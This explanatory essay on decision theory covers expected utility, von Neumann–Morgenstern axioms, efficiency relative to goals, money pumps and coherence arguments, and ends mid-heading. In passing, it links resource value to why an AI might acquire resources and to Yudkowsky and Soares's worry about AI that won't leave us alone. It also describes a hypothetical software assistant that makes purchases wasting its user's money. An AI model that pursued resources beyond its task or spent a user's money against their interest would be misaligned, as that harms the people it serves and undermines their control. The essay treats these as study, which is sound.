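# Economic rationality relative to preferences, and agents whose preferences combine many sub-preferences

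## Preferences, utility functions and scarce resources

In economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person or a firm. Its preferences are its ranking of the possible outcomes, and a utility function represents that ranking by giving higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use these ideas mostly to explain trade and gambling, but they also apply to complaints about waste. Someone who complains that fuel, money or time is being wasted means that it could have achieved more in another use, but that doesn't settle what counts as more.

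Two neighbours each buy a litre of lamp oil a day. One burns it in a stove to heat her house and goes to bed at dusk. The other burns it in a lamp to read by and is warm enough in a coat. She calls his lamp wasteful because nearly all the oil's energy becomes heat he doesn't need, and he calls her stove wasteful because it gives no light to read by. They agree on how much heat and light a litre gives but disagree about which use is wasteful.

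A German engineer built a business on much the same disagreement. According to the broadcaster DW's *Bright and warm* (2010), Siegfried Rotthaeuser got round a European Union ban on bright incandescent bulbs by importing them from China and selling them as small heaters, which he called "heatballs". He had calculated that the bulbs turn 5% of the energy they use into light and 95% into heat. This makes each bulb a very inefficient lamp but, as he told the press, a heater with 95% efficiency. The Local reported that officials in Cologne were not persuaded and that customs held a delivery at the airport. On its website, Heatball, the seller cited the regulation's definition of a lamp as a source "made in order to produce an optical radiation". Under that definition, whether the object is a lamp depends on what it was made for.

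The neighbours would have nothing to argue about if oil were free and endless. Lionel Robbins put this kind of scarcity at the centre of economics in a 1932 essay, where he defined the subject by "ends and scarce means which have alternative uses" (quoted in Mongin 2018). A resource, in this sense, can serve several goals, but once spent on one it is unavailable for the others. In another passage, quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2023) in *Quotation of the day*, Robbins wrote that ends, whether noble or base, have an economic aspect whenever reaching some of them means sacrificing others, and that the economist is not concerned with ends as such.

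### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A over B, and it is indifferent if it would be equally willing to take either. A preference ordering ranks all the outcomes in this way, with ties allowed, and is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. For example, the man with the lamp can say whether he would rather have a cold bright evening or a warm dark one, or that he doesn't mind. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the man would rather read than talk, and rather talk than sleep, he would rather read than sleep.

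There are apparent counterexamples to both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares the lives of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine. There may be no good answer to which life contains more good, yet giving each a utility forces a comparison. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* challenges transitivity with the example of Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle, and an agent with circular preferences is open to a "money pump", a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it poorer.

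The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, would describe the outcomes more finely. Staying at home is cowardly when the alternative was the mountains but not when it was Rome, so these are two different outcomes, and Maurice can rank them separately without having circular preferences. But almost any behaviour can be made to look consistent if the outcomes are described finely enough. Carlsmith accepts this, and asks in each case whether the agent really has such finely divided preferences.

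If an agent has a complete and transitive ordering over a finite set of outcomes, any numbers that preserve the order can serve as its utility function. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that utility could represent only the order of preferences, because choosing tea over coffee doesn't show how strongly someone prefers it.

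An order is too little, however, for an agent that does not know what its choice will lead to. The usual rule for such cases is to compare expected utilities. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She most prefers being dry with her hands free, then being dry and carrying the umbrella, then being wet. The two utility functions below both rank the outcomes in that order.

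| Utility function | Choice | Rain (60%) | No rain (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First | Leave it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second | Take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | Leave it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

She should take the umbrella on the first function and leave it on the second. Both functions rank the outcomes in the same order, but they place the middle outcome, carrying the umbrella, at different points between the worst and the best. It is halfway up on the first function and a third of the way up on the second. Leaving the umbrella gives her a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, so its expected utility is 40% of the way up. That is lower than the utility of carrying the umbrella on the first function and higher on the second.

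### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Choices can reveal that position between worst and best, provided they include gambles. Frank Ramsey saw this in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered it and published a simpler version in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which became the foundation of modern expected utility theory.

Carlsmith explains the method with an agent that prefers puppies to frogs, frogs to flowers and flowers to mud. Puppies, the best outcome, have a utility of 1, and mud, the worst, has a utility of 0. To find the utility of frogs, we vary the odds in a lottery between puppies and mud until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and frogs for certain. If that happens when the chance of puppies is 80%, frogs have a utility of 0.8. If it happens at 10% for flowers, they have a utility of 0.1. A lottery with a 30% chance of frogs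 and a 70% chance of flowers is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 to this agent, as much as a 31% chance of puppies and a 69% chance of mud.

The method works only for agents whose preferences over lotteries are orderly enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the exact conditions, usually as four axioms. Completeness and transitivity return, now applied to lotteries as well as to plain outcomes. The other two are new:

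- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with A in it to the same lottery with B in A's place. An agent that prefers puppies to mud should prefer "puppies on heads, flowers on tails" to "mud on heads, flowers on tails", whatever it thinks of flowers.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other one is worse. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every chance of it, however tiny. Carlsmith applies this to death: there is some risk of dying so small that he would run it to swap a mediocre restaurant for a good one.

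*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth axiom, that the agent cares only about the final probabilities and not about how many stages a lottery has. Four-axiom versions include this assumption in their concept of a lottery.

The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. That function is unique, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

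The agent does not have to calculate anything; it only has to choose as if it did. The theorem also does not determine whether a given thing has preferences, or which ones. Carlsmith considers the objection that a rock maximizes a utility function on which sitting still is best, and that a man who twitches at random maximizes one on which exactly those twitches are best. He replies that neither has those preferences. If the twitching man were offered one button that creates a world in which he twitches in just this way and another that makes him well, he would not consistently press the first; he would twitch until he hit one or the other. The axioms do constrain a real set of preferences, because no utility function can represent a circular ranking.

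The freedom to choose a zero and a unit has an exact form. If u represents an agent's preferences in the theorem's sense, so does every function

u′(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a greater than 0,

and no other function does. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation: multiply by a positive number, then add a constant. Because probabilities sum to one, the expected utility of every option changes by the same rule, and so the ranking of options stays as it was. If we double the walker's first set of utilities and add 7, taking the umbrella scores 17 and leaving it scores 15, where before they scored 5 and 4.

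Temperature scales work the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so it is meaningless to call the second temperature twice the first. For the same reason, it is meaningless to say that an outcome with utility 10 is twice as good as one with utility 5, or that an outcome with utility 0 is worthless. The philosopher John Broome points out in *Lessons from economics* that the ratio between differences stays the same on every scale. If the difference in utility between D and C is half the difference between B and A on one of these functions, it is half on all of them.

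The theorem also provides no common scale for comparing two agents' utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens equating Alice's 10 with Bob's 10 to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving.

### Opportunity cost and marginal value

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value, to the agent, of the best alternative it gives up. Suppose that burning a litre of oil in the stove raises the first neighbour's utility by 8, compared with leaving it in the can, and that burning it in a lamp raises her utility by 1. Her opportunity cost of lighting the lamp is 8. If she could also sell the litre and buy bread worth 3 to her, the cost would still be 8, because she could not have had both the warmth and the bread. Suppose the second neighbour would gain 2 from the stove and 6 from the lamp. His opportunity cost of lighting the lamp is then 2. These figures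 show that she gains more from the stove than the lamp, and he gains more from the lamp than the stove, but they don't allow either neighbour to compare her 8 with his 6.

Marginal value is the extra utility an agent gets from one more unit of a resource in a given use. It usually depends on how much the agent has already put there. The first litre of fuel in the stove makes a freezing house bearable, while a third makes a warm one slightly warmer. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that extra money is likewise worth less to someone who already has more. He imagined a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. The average prize is 10,000, so a rich man does well to buy the ticket, but a pauper does not, because the 9,000 ducats he could lose matter far more to him than the 11,000 he could gain.

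The claim that marginal value falls is meaningful only if choices between gambles fix the utility scale. If one, two and three litres have utilities of 8, 13 and 15, each litre adds less than the one before. If the utilities are instead 1, 3 and 9, the order is the same, but each litre adds more than the one before. If choices revealed only an order, as Pareto believed, nobody could say which description was true.

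### Three meanings of "utility"

Writers use the word "utility" for at least three things, and switching between them within an argument leads to mistakes. In the first sense, utility summarizes a person's choices. The economist David Friedman writes in *Utility* that when economists say an apple has more utility to someone than an orange, they mean only that this person, given the choice, will take the apple.

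The second sense is strength of desire, meaning how much an agent, on balance, wants something to be the case. This is part of the agent's inner state, and it might explain the choices that the first sense only describes. The two senses are closely related because choices are much of our evidence for desires. If someone gets out of bed from a sense of duty, it would be odd to insist that their desire to stay in bed was stronger. The senses are still distinct, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields only a function that fits an agent's choices. Saying that this function is the agent's true utility function requires a further premise, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists separately.

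The third meaning of "utility" is welfare, or how well things go for someone. Bentham and Mill meant something like this when they used the word for pleasure or happiness, and Broome thinks that economists and philosophers should stop using it this way. A parent can prefer to die so that a child may live, and a utility function that represents this preference assigns higher utility to the outcome in which the parent dies.

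Even a selfish agent's utility need not be proportional to her good. Suppose that a day is exactly as good for someone as the number of hours she spends on philosophy. She may still prefer one certain hour to an even chance of two hours or none, because she dislikes risk to the good itself. Kenneth Arrow made the general point in 1951. We could square an agent's utilities and describe the same behaviour as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. The usual scale is convenient for describing how the agent chooses, but that does not show that it measures welfare. John Harsanyi disagreed, and took these utilities to measure the importance that people attach to their goals. Broome replies that this argument depends on the word "utility", though he credits Harsanyi with a better one.

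From here on, "utility" means a summary of an agent's choices, or a measure of desire where an argument depends on what the agent wants, but never welfare.

### Two claims

The quarrel over the oil suggests that a use of resources is economical or wasteful only relative to some utility function. On this view, the neighbours' complaints do not contradict each other, because each neighbour is implicitly judging by their own preferences, and no further fact about the oil could show that one is right and the other wrong.

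A single utility function can also combine many preferences. Each neighbour so far has wanted one thing, but most agents want many. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a discussion on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a diver. If her gear fails, she will fight to reach the surface, but she doesn't keep a growing stockpile of oxygen at home. She also wants wealth, good experiences and a better world, which are much harder to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat her preferences as the sum of all of these, and they treat an artificial agent's preferences the same way.

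Written out, the claim is that one agent's utility function may be a weighted sum of many,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is the utility function of one sub-preference, such as warmth or light, and each w is a fixed weight. Harsanyi derived a sum of this form for groups of people; here the parts belong to one decision-maker. A weight means nothing apart from the scale of the function it multiplies. If we double every number in the function for warmth and halve its weight, the agent chooses exactly as before.

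## Why efficiency needs a standard of value

The neighbours might try to settle their quarrel over the oil by measuring efficiency, which engineers state as a percentage and which seems to owe nothing to anyone's tastes. But the usual definition already contains a judgement. ASA Standards' glossary entry *efficiency* gives it as the "ratio of the useful output of a device to its total input". The argument that efficiency needs a standard of value turns on the word "useful":

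1. The efficiency of a process is a comparison of its output with its input.
2. The total amount of energy never changes. If we count all of it, output equals input, and every process scores 100%.
3. So a measure that ranks one process above another must count only part of the output, the useful part.
4. Which part is useful depends on what somebody wants.

It follows that a ranking by efficiency depends on what somebody wants.

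The economist Frank Knight used this argument in *The Ethics of Competition* (1923) against Thorstein Veblen, who wanted society to transfer control of industry from financiers to technicians. Knight reasoned that, in purely mechanical terms, all efficiencies would equal 100%, because whatever goes into a device comes out in some form. With an electric motor, the distinction between useful motion and useless heat is too clear to argue about. But when there is more than one kind of useful output or costly input, we need a measure of usefulness before we can discuss efficiency.

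Suppose a steam engine turns 15 of every 100 units of energy in its fuel into motion, and its owner pipes the exhaust steam into radiators, which put another 60 units into a cold workshop as heat. The engine's efficiency is now 75% if he values a unit of heat as much as a unit of motion, and 30% if he values it a quarter as much. In July, when the heat is worth nothing to him, the efficiency falls back to 15%.

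An economy has thousands of outputs, and Knight thought that technicians had no way to weigh them against each other. In a passage that the blog Cafe Hayek reproduces, he predicted that military experts would spend everything on the army and navy, while doctors could use it all "and more, for health". He concluded that "mechanical or technical efficiency is a meaningless combination of words".

Paul Heyne reached the same conclusion in his entry on efficiency for the online library Econlib. He describes an engineer who judges one machine more efficient than another because it does more work per unit of energy. Heyne points out that the engineer is counting only the useful work, and "useful" is an evaluative term. Economic efficiency therefore compares the value of ends with the value of means, and physical quantities alone cannot replace either value.

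If two motors draw the same current and one delivers more motion, the engineer's comparison is clear to anyone who wants motion and a lower electricity bill, so "meaningless" is too strong. The argument shows only that the comparison depends on those wants, which go unmentioned because everyone in the workshop shares them.

The neighbours do not share theirs. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, every litre of oil is worth 8 to her in the stove and 1 in the lamp, while to him it is worth 2 in the stove and 6 in the lamp. A litre releases about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy in either one. The table shows three ways to divide ten litres.

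| Allocation | Litres in stove | Litres in lamp | Energy released | Utility, first neighbour | Utility, second neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 100 kWh | 66 | 28 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 100 kWh | 45 | 40 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 100 kWh | 24 | 52 |

She ranks A first and C last, and he ranks C first and A last. Each row has more light and less heat near the stove than the one before, so measuring heat and light separately would not settle the ranking. Somebody still has to decide how much light makes up for a given loss of warmth.

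None of this makes the ends good. In an address published in Emmett (2011), *Efficiency and the Social Ideal*, Knight remarked that one can work as efficiently for a bad end as for a good one. Decades later, in *Laissez Faire Pro and Con*, Knight (1967) added that "if wants are bad, efficiency is harmful". He also thought that wants were open to argument, and wrote in the 1923 article that people dispute about tastes more than about anything else.

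### Available energy and the second law

The second premise is true of energy, but engineers can count other physical quantities. By the second law of thermodynamics, no engine running in a cycle can turn heat entirely into work, and heat at the temperature of its surroundings can do no work. A litre of oil can drive a pump. Once the oil has burned and its heat has spread through the outside air, the energy still exists but can't drive anything.

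Josiah Willard Gibbs introduced a measure of this difference in 1873, and Joseph Keenan adapted it for power generation and refrigeration in the 1940s and 50s, according to Beyond this Brief Anomaly's *The engineering view of systemic efficiency* (2013). The available energy of a system is the most work it could do while coming into equilibrium with its environment. For heat supplied at absolute temperature T, in surroundings at temperature T₀, the available fraction is

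1 − T₀/T.

Heat at 900 kelvin in surroundings at 300 kelvin could therefore yield two thirds of its energy as work. Heat that enters a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin) when it is 0 °C (273 kelvin) outside could yield only about 7%.

So Heyne was wrong when he wrote that every process is perfectly efficient from a strictly physical standpoint. Real processes destroy available energy, some much more than others, and an engineer can rank them by the share that survives without asking what anybody wants. The first neighbour's stove ranks low. Even if all its heat stays in the house, it destroys about 93% of the oil's available energy. She would want to know that an ideal engine burning the same oil to drive a heat pump could, in principle, bring more than ten times as much heat indoors.

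But she would want to know it because she wants heat. A retreating army might burn its own fuel depot so that the enemy cannot use it. The fire destroys nearly all of the fuel's available energy, which is what the general wants, and a method that left more of it intact would serve him worse. Physics determines how much available work each process destroys, but calling that destruction a loss assumes that someone wanted the work or something it could have provided.

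A defender of the physical measure could answer that nearly every goal takes work of some kind, so nearly every agent has reason to save available energy. That is plausible, and it matters a great deal for the later question of why an AI might acquire resources. But it makes the value of available energy depend on what agents want, and although many agents want to save it, the general with his burning depot does not.

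The efficiency figure also depends on what the analyst chooses to count as input. Beyond this Brief Anomaly's *Analytic perspectives on efficiency* (2013) shows this with coal-fired and nuclear power stations. Suppose a furnace releases 100 units of heat, of which 88 reach the steam and 35 leave the station as electricity. The station is 35% efficient if we count all the heat from the coal as input, and about 40% efficient if we count only the heat that reaches the steam. The owner will prefer the first figure because he pays for the coal, while the turbine designer, who has no control over the furnace, has good reason to use the second.

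### Dividing by resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when he tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to any mind. He started from "optimization power", which measures how small a fraction of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one the mind achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the mind has exerted 10 bits of optimization. A mediocre mind could score highly by using more time or more computers, so in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of 28 October 2008, he proposed dividing optimization power by the resources needed.

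The economist Robin Hanson replied that dividing by resources made little sense. He recommended a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs and features, and can be used to calculate how much the output rises when a single input increases. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, conceded that his own method was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the minds may not be equally well designed. He was less sure that Hanson's method avoided this problem, since it also divides extra output by extra input.

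Both methods also need a way to add up different inputs. Processor time and computer memory have no common unit until someone sets their relative value. Economists would look up the market prices, but in Yudkowsky's view this only passes the problem to the traders: "Someone has to do the valuing." Watching how the mind itself trades them off doesn't solve the problem either. If it treats two units of processor time as worth one unit of memory, memory may be twice as useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processor. Yudkowsky allowed that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. Minds that use different resources may then have no ranking relative to each other.

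A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if a resource is something that has an opportunity cost to spend, then whether a thing is a resource to an agent depends on the agent's goals. For example, exhaust steam is not a resource to a factory owner who has at most one use for it, but it becomes one if he wants to heat both a workshop and a greenhouse and has only enough steam for one of them.

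The commenter also concluded that it never makes sense to ask how efficiently an agent uses its resources to satisfy its *entire* set of final goals. An example supports this. One plan burns ten litres of oil and gives an agent a utility of 20, while another burns five litres and gives 15. The second plan yields more utility per litre (3 rather than 2), but the agent should not base its choice on that ratio. If the five litres left over are of no use to the agent, it should choose the first plan. If they are of use, the utility they will bring belongs in the second plan's total, and the agent should compare the totals.

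The ratio also depends on the arbitrary zero of the utility scale. If we subtract 15 from every utility, the plans score 0.5 and 0 per litre, so the first ranks higher. Ratios are safer for intermediate goals. A driver can sensibly measure kilometres per litre, because distance has a true zero and the fuel she saves is worth something to her for other uses.

### Whose values count

For a single agent, the standard is its own utility function. When economists call a market or a policy efficient, they are dealing with many agents, and they use "efficient" in at least three ways.

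An economy has *productive efficiency* when it cannot make more of one good without making less of another. To apply this standard, people only need to agree on which things are goods and that more of each is better than less. But such limited agreement doesn't settle how much of each good to make, since an economy that makes only guns and one that makes only butter can both be productively efficient.

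*Pareto efficiency*, named after Vilfredo Pareto, depends on everyone's preferences. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off, judged by their own preferences, without making someone else worse off, judged by theirs. This standard doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, so it leaves most disputes open. If the first neighbour owned all the oil in the village and had a use for every drop, the allocation would be Pareto efficient however cold the others were, because taking even a litre from her would make her worse off.

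The third kind measures value in money, and it does settle disputes. Heyne explains that, by this standard, land is used most efficiently when it belongs to whoever will pay the most for it. Farmers and hunters were shooting hawks as vermin, so in 1934 the founders of the Hawk Mountain Sanctuary Association bought a Pennsylvania mountain where people hunted the birds and turned it into a sanctuary. In Heyne's view, their winning bid showed that a sanctuary was the most efficient use of the mountain, and he doubts that they could have persuaded politicians in time.

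The only values that count here are those of people who are willing *and able* to pay. Heyne discusses the critics' example of a rich dowager who wants scarce milk to wash her diamonds and outbids the mother of an undernourished infant. He finds the example strained, because markets nearly always supply the infant as well, and he answers that every concept of efficiency has to use some measure of value. That is true, but it isn't a reason to choose money over other measures. If Bernoulli was right that a ducat means less to a rich man than to a pauper, the higher bidder may be the one who wants the milk less.

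Much of the disagreement about whether economists care too much about efficiency comes from switching between these standards. Cafe Hayek (2026) calls it ignorant to complain that economists are obsessed with efficiency when people also care about other things. The blog is right if efficiency means getting the most of whatever a person wants, since that already includes those other things. But the complaint has some force when efficiency is measured in money.

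Dorf on Law's *Everything Is Both Efficient and Inefficient as a Matter of Economics* (2019) asks whether the concept of efficiency is empty, since one could honestly call any policy both efficient and inefficient. The table of oil allocations suggests a milder conclusion. Allocation A is the best of the three on one utility function and the worst on the other, so both descriptions are honest, and each is definite once the speaker has named the function.

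### Rothbard's objections

In *The Myth of Efficiency*, Murray Rothbard (1979) responded to the economist Mario Rizzo, who had argued that efficiency has no meaning apart from specified ends. Rothbard thought Rizzo had conceded too much, and that the concept was worthless even for one person pursuing her own ends.

His first reason is that nobody has perfect knowledge. To act efficiently, a person would have to know the best technology, what other people will do and what nature will do, so in his view no action is ever efficient. This standard uses hindsight, whereas expected utility uses the information the agent has when she chooses. If the chance of rain was 60%, the walker who left her umbrella at home and got soaked may still have made the best choice.

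Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* offers a comparative standard that doesn't require perfect knowledge either. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if its strategy always does at least as well by the agent's own preferences as the best strategy the observer can think of. An ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as efficient, because the player won't find a better move than the program's, even though the program may be far from perfect. Rothbard himself relies on a similar comparison when he says people learn as they act and become "more proficient" at pursuing their ends.

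The second objection is that ends change in the course of an action, whether because a person learns something or on a whim. A woman might buy a piano in January and by December prefer to paint. The money was well spent by her January preferences but wasted by her December ones. Each verdict is clear enough, contrary to Rothbard's inference that efficiency becomes meaningless in such a case. But the relative view has no rule for choosing between the verdicts, and anyone who plans across a change of mind needs one.

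Rothbard's third objection, which concerns conflict between people, is much stronger. Suppose some people badly want everyone to live in identical conditions and wear the same shapeless blue garment. Others would count as harm what these people count as product. Or suppose one group wants to enslave another. The oppressors will want their programme carried out efficiently, while their victims will hope for as much inefficiency as possible. "Social" efficiency can't be summed across both groups unless somebody decides how much each group's ends should count, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies no common scale for doing so. Yet the victims' hope makes sense only if efficiency can be defined by the oppressors' standard. Rothbard grants this, agreeing with Rizzo that efficiency "can only be meaningful relative to a given goal".

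He adds that costs are subjective, so no outsider can measure them. A strong swimmer seems able to rescue a drowning man easily, but the man is an old enemy, and a court cannot know how costly the swimmer would find the rescue. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had likewise described the economic problem of society as using resources well for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". This is a serious obstacle for a court or a planning office, but it is a limit on what outsiders can find out, and the swimmer has his preferences whether or not the court can discover them.

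One person's preferences can also conflict, as when they want both warmth and light from the same litre of oil. But a single agent has to choose, and its choices show how much light it will give up for a little more warmth. There is no such exchange rate between two neighbours' preferences until somebody imposes one.

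## Waste that shows without knowing an agent's goals

If a man makes a series of trades and ends up with what he had at the start, minus the fees, we seem able to say that he wasted his money even if we know nothing about his goals. If that is right, the claim that waste exists only relative to some utility function has at least one exception.

### Paying to go in a circle

Maurice's circular preferences among Rome, home and the mountains made him vulnerable to this kind of money pump. Yudkowsky describes one trade by trade in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The waiter is about to hand her a slice of mushroom.

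1. She pays a penny to have pineapple instead.
2. The waiter offers onion in place of the pineapple at no charge, and she accepts.
3. He offers mushroom in place of the onion, again at no charge, and she accepts.

She now has the slice she started with and one penny less. Together, her trades are a *dominated choice*, meaning that some available alternative was at least as good in every respect that counts and better in one. If she had kept her slice, she would have the same pizza and still have the penny. The argument doesn't depend on which topping is best, because any of the six ways to rank the three without ties would have prevented the circular trades.

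But the argument depends on her wanting the penny. Yudkowsky admits this in a footnote, and suggests that the penny can stand for the time she spent swapping slices, which she could have used for something else. He also quotes Steve Omohundro's version, in which someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Calling that time wasted still assumes something about what the agent wants, because a passenger who enjoys taxi rides has lost nothing.

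The argument also assumes a fixed set of outcomes. As with Maurice, describing the outcomes in more detail can remove the circle. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He wanted to see Paris for a while and then come back, so he was not money-pumped, even though he paid twice and ended up where he started.

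Finally, the diner's preferences have to stay the same. If she wanted pineapple when she paid and stopped wanting it a minute later, she bought something she wanted at the time, like the woman who bought a piano in January and preferred painting by December.

Pumps can also work on preferences between gambles. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles only halves the chances of winning in the first, so these preferences violate the independence axiom.

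Suppose someone with both preferences will get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she will get either the certain million or the 90% gamble, depending on a switch that is now set to the million. Before the toss she faces the second pair, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, she faces the first pair, so she pays another penny to move it back. She would have saved one penny on heads and two on tails by leaving the switch alone. Yudkowsky allows that she might value the feeling of certainty itself, but he doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million.

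### A hospital that could save more lives

Yudkowsky's hospital example doesn't require the agent to want money. Robert, an administrator, has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. These are some of his options:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new liver for Johnny, aged five | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
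| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

Suppose Robert pays for the liver and turns down ten dialysis machines, each of which would have saved three people. The same million dollars could have saved 30 lives instead of one. More generally, if he pays more for a life in one place than he refuses to pay in another, he can usually save more lives by moving money between them. So if he is saving as many lives as he can, we can describe him as buying lives at a consistent price. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option that costs more.

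Robert need not have any such price in mind, and his choices may not determine an exact one. If he accepts every option below $500,000 and refuses every option above $600,000, with no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. Options that exceed his budget are also exceptions. He can't spend $200 million to save 100,000 people, even though that is only $2,000 each.

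In a 2000 experiment, most people who read about Johnny were angry at Robert for even considering the question. Some may have thought that refusing to treat a particular sick child is wrong in a way that counting lives misses. If Robert agreed, the liver would not be a waste by his own standard.

The verdict also depends on whether he counts all lives equally. Suppose a child's life matters five times as much to him as an old person's. He might then move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. This saves six fewer people, but it is not waste by his standard. Now suppose he twice moves money the other way, each time giving up one child to save two old people. After all three moves, he saves as many children as he did at the start, but four fewer old people. This is waste however he weighs children against old people, as long as he wants to save people of both ages.

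We can detect this waste without knowing Robert's weights, but we need to know which things he wants more of and that he could have moved the money as described.

### The measuring stick

In these examples, we know from the outset what the resources are. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, calls the difficulty of identifying them when we aren't told the *measuring stick problem*. He argues that pump arguments and related, more mathematical ones all take some resource as given and use it to measure everything else. More of the resource must be better, other things being equal, and amounts of it must add up. We can then infer that an agent prefers X to Y if it will give up some of the resource to get from Y to X, and that it has wasted some if it ends up somewhere it could have reached using less.

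If a diner pays a dollar for each step around the circle of toppings, either she has no utility function over toppings, or she doesn't always prefer more money when the topping is the same. If every swap were free, we could still see that her choices form a circle, but we could not point to anything she had lost.

Wentworth asks what program could pick out the resources in a simulated world with strange physics. In our own world, we would start with energy and money because they help with so many goals. An agent that throws them away will probably not have much effect on the world. He describes this argument as intuitive rather than mathematical, and the general who burns his own depot is an exception to it.

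It also matters who holds the resource. More fuel in the world is bad for the general if the enemy has it. We therefore have to measure resources *under the agent's control*, so we must first work out where the agent is. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals doesn't yet know what to count, so can't tell whether anything has been wasted.

### Behaviour that maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that even consistency tells us little, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. His example is a robot that only twitches, much like Carlsmith's twitching man. The robot perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to whatever it actually does, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. The diner who goes in a circle maximizes a similar function. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard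 Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it.

This *triviality objection* supports the relative view of waste. Whatever an agent does, it wasted nothing according to some utility function, but that function only restates the behaviour as a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, suggests asking whether it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximizer. It is not a good idea for the robot, because we would have to know every twitch before we could write down the function.

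Wentworth answers that the objection depends on an uninteresting choice of resources and outcomes. The diner may well have a utility function over histories of pizza swaps, but if she always wants more money, the pump shows that she has none over toppings. Wentworth and David Lorell make a similar point without money or trades in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). They prove that some behaviour can't be the best way to pursue any values over final outcomes, unless all those outcomes are equally good.

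In a version of their example, a robot can move between any two rooms of a house each minute. Only its location at noon matters, and it always stays in the room where it starts. If it valued the kitchen above the hall, staying in the hall would be suboptimal, and the same holds for any other pair of rooms. Its behaviour can therefore be optimal only if it values every room equally.

This shows that consistency is not an empty requirement once we have fixed the outcomes. But the theorem works only because nothing before noon has any value. If the robot dislikes moving, it may be right to stay in the hall even though it would rather be in the kitchen. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if we can assign any value to earlier steps, any behaviour is optimal under some assignment. Their reply to Shah therefore depends on knowing something about the agent's goals, which we were trying to do without.

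Grace looks for this information inside the agent. In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than he got for $5. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or liked talking to the program that sells memberships. But if the mechanism behind its choices favours a good membership and more money for the user, the assistant is wasting money by its own standard.

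Behaviour alone may not show whether an inactive agent is content or wasting time. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple is losing an afternoon that both partners wanted to spend elsewhere.

### Agents without a utility function

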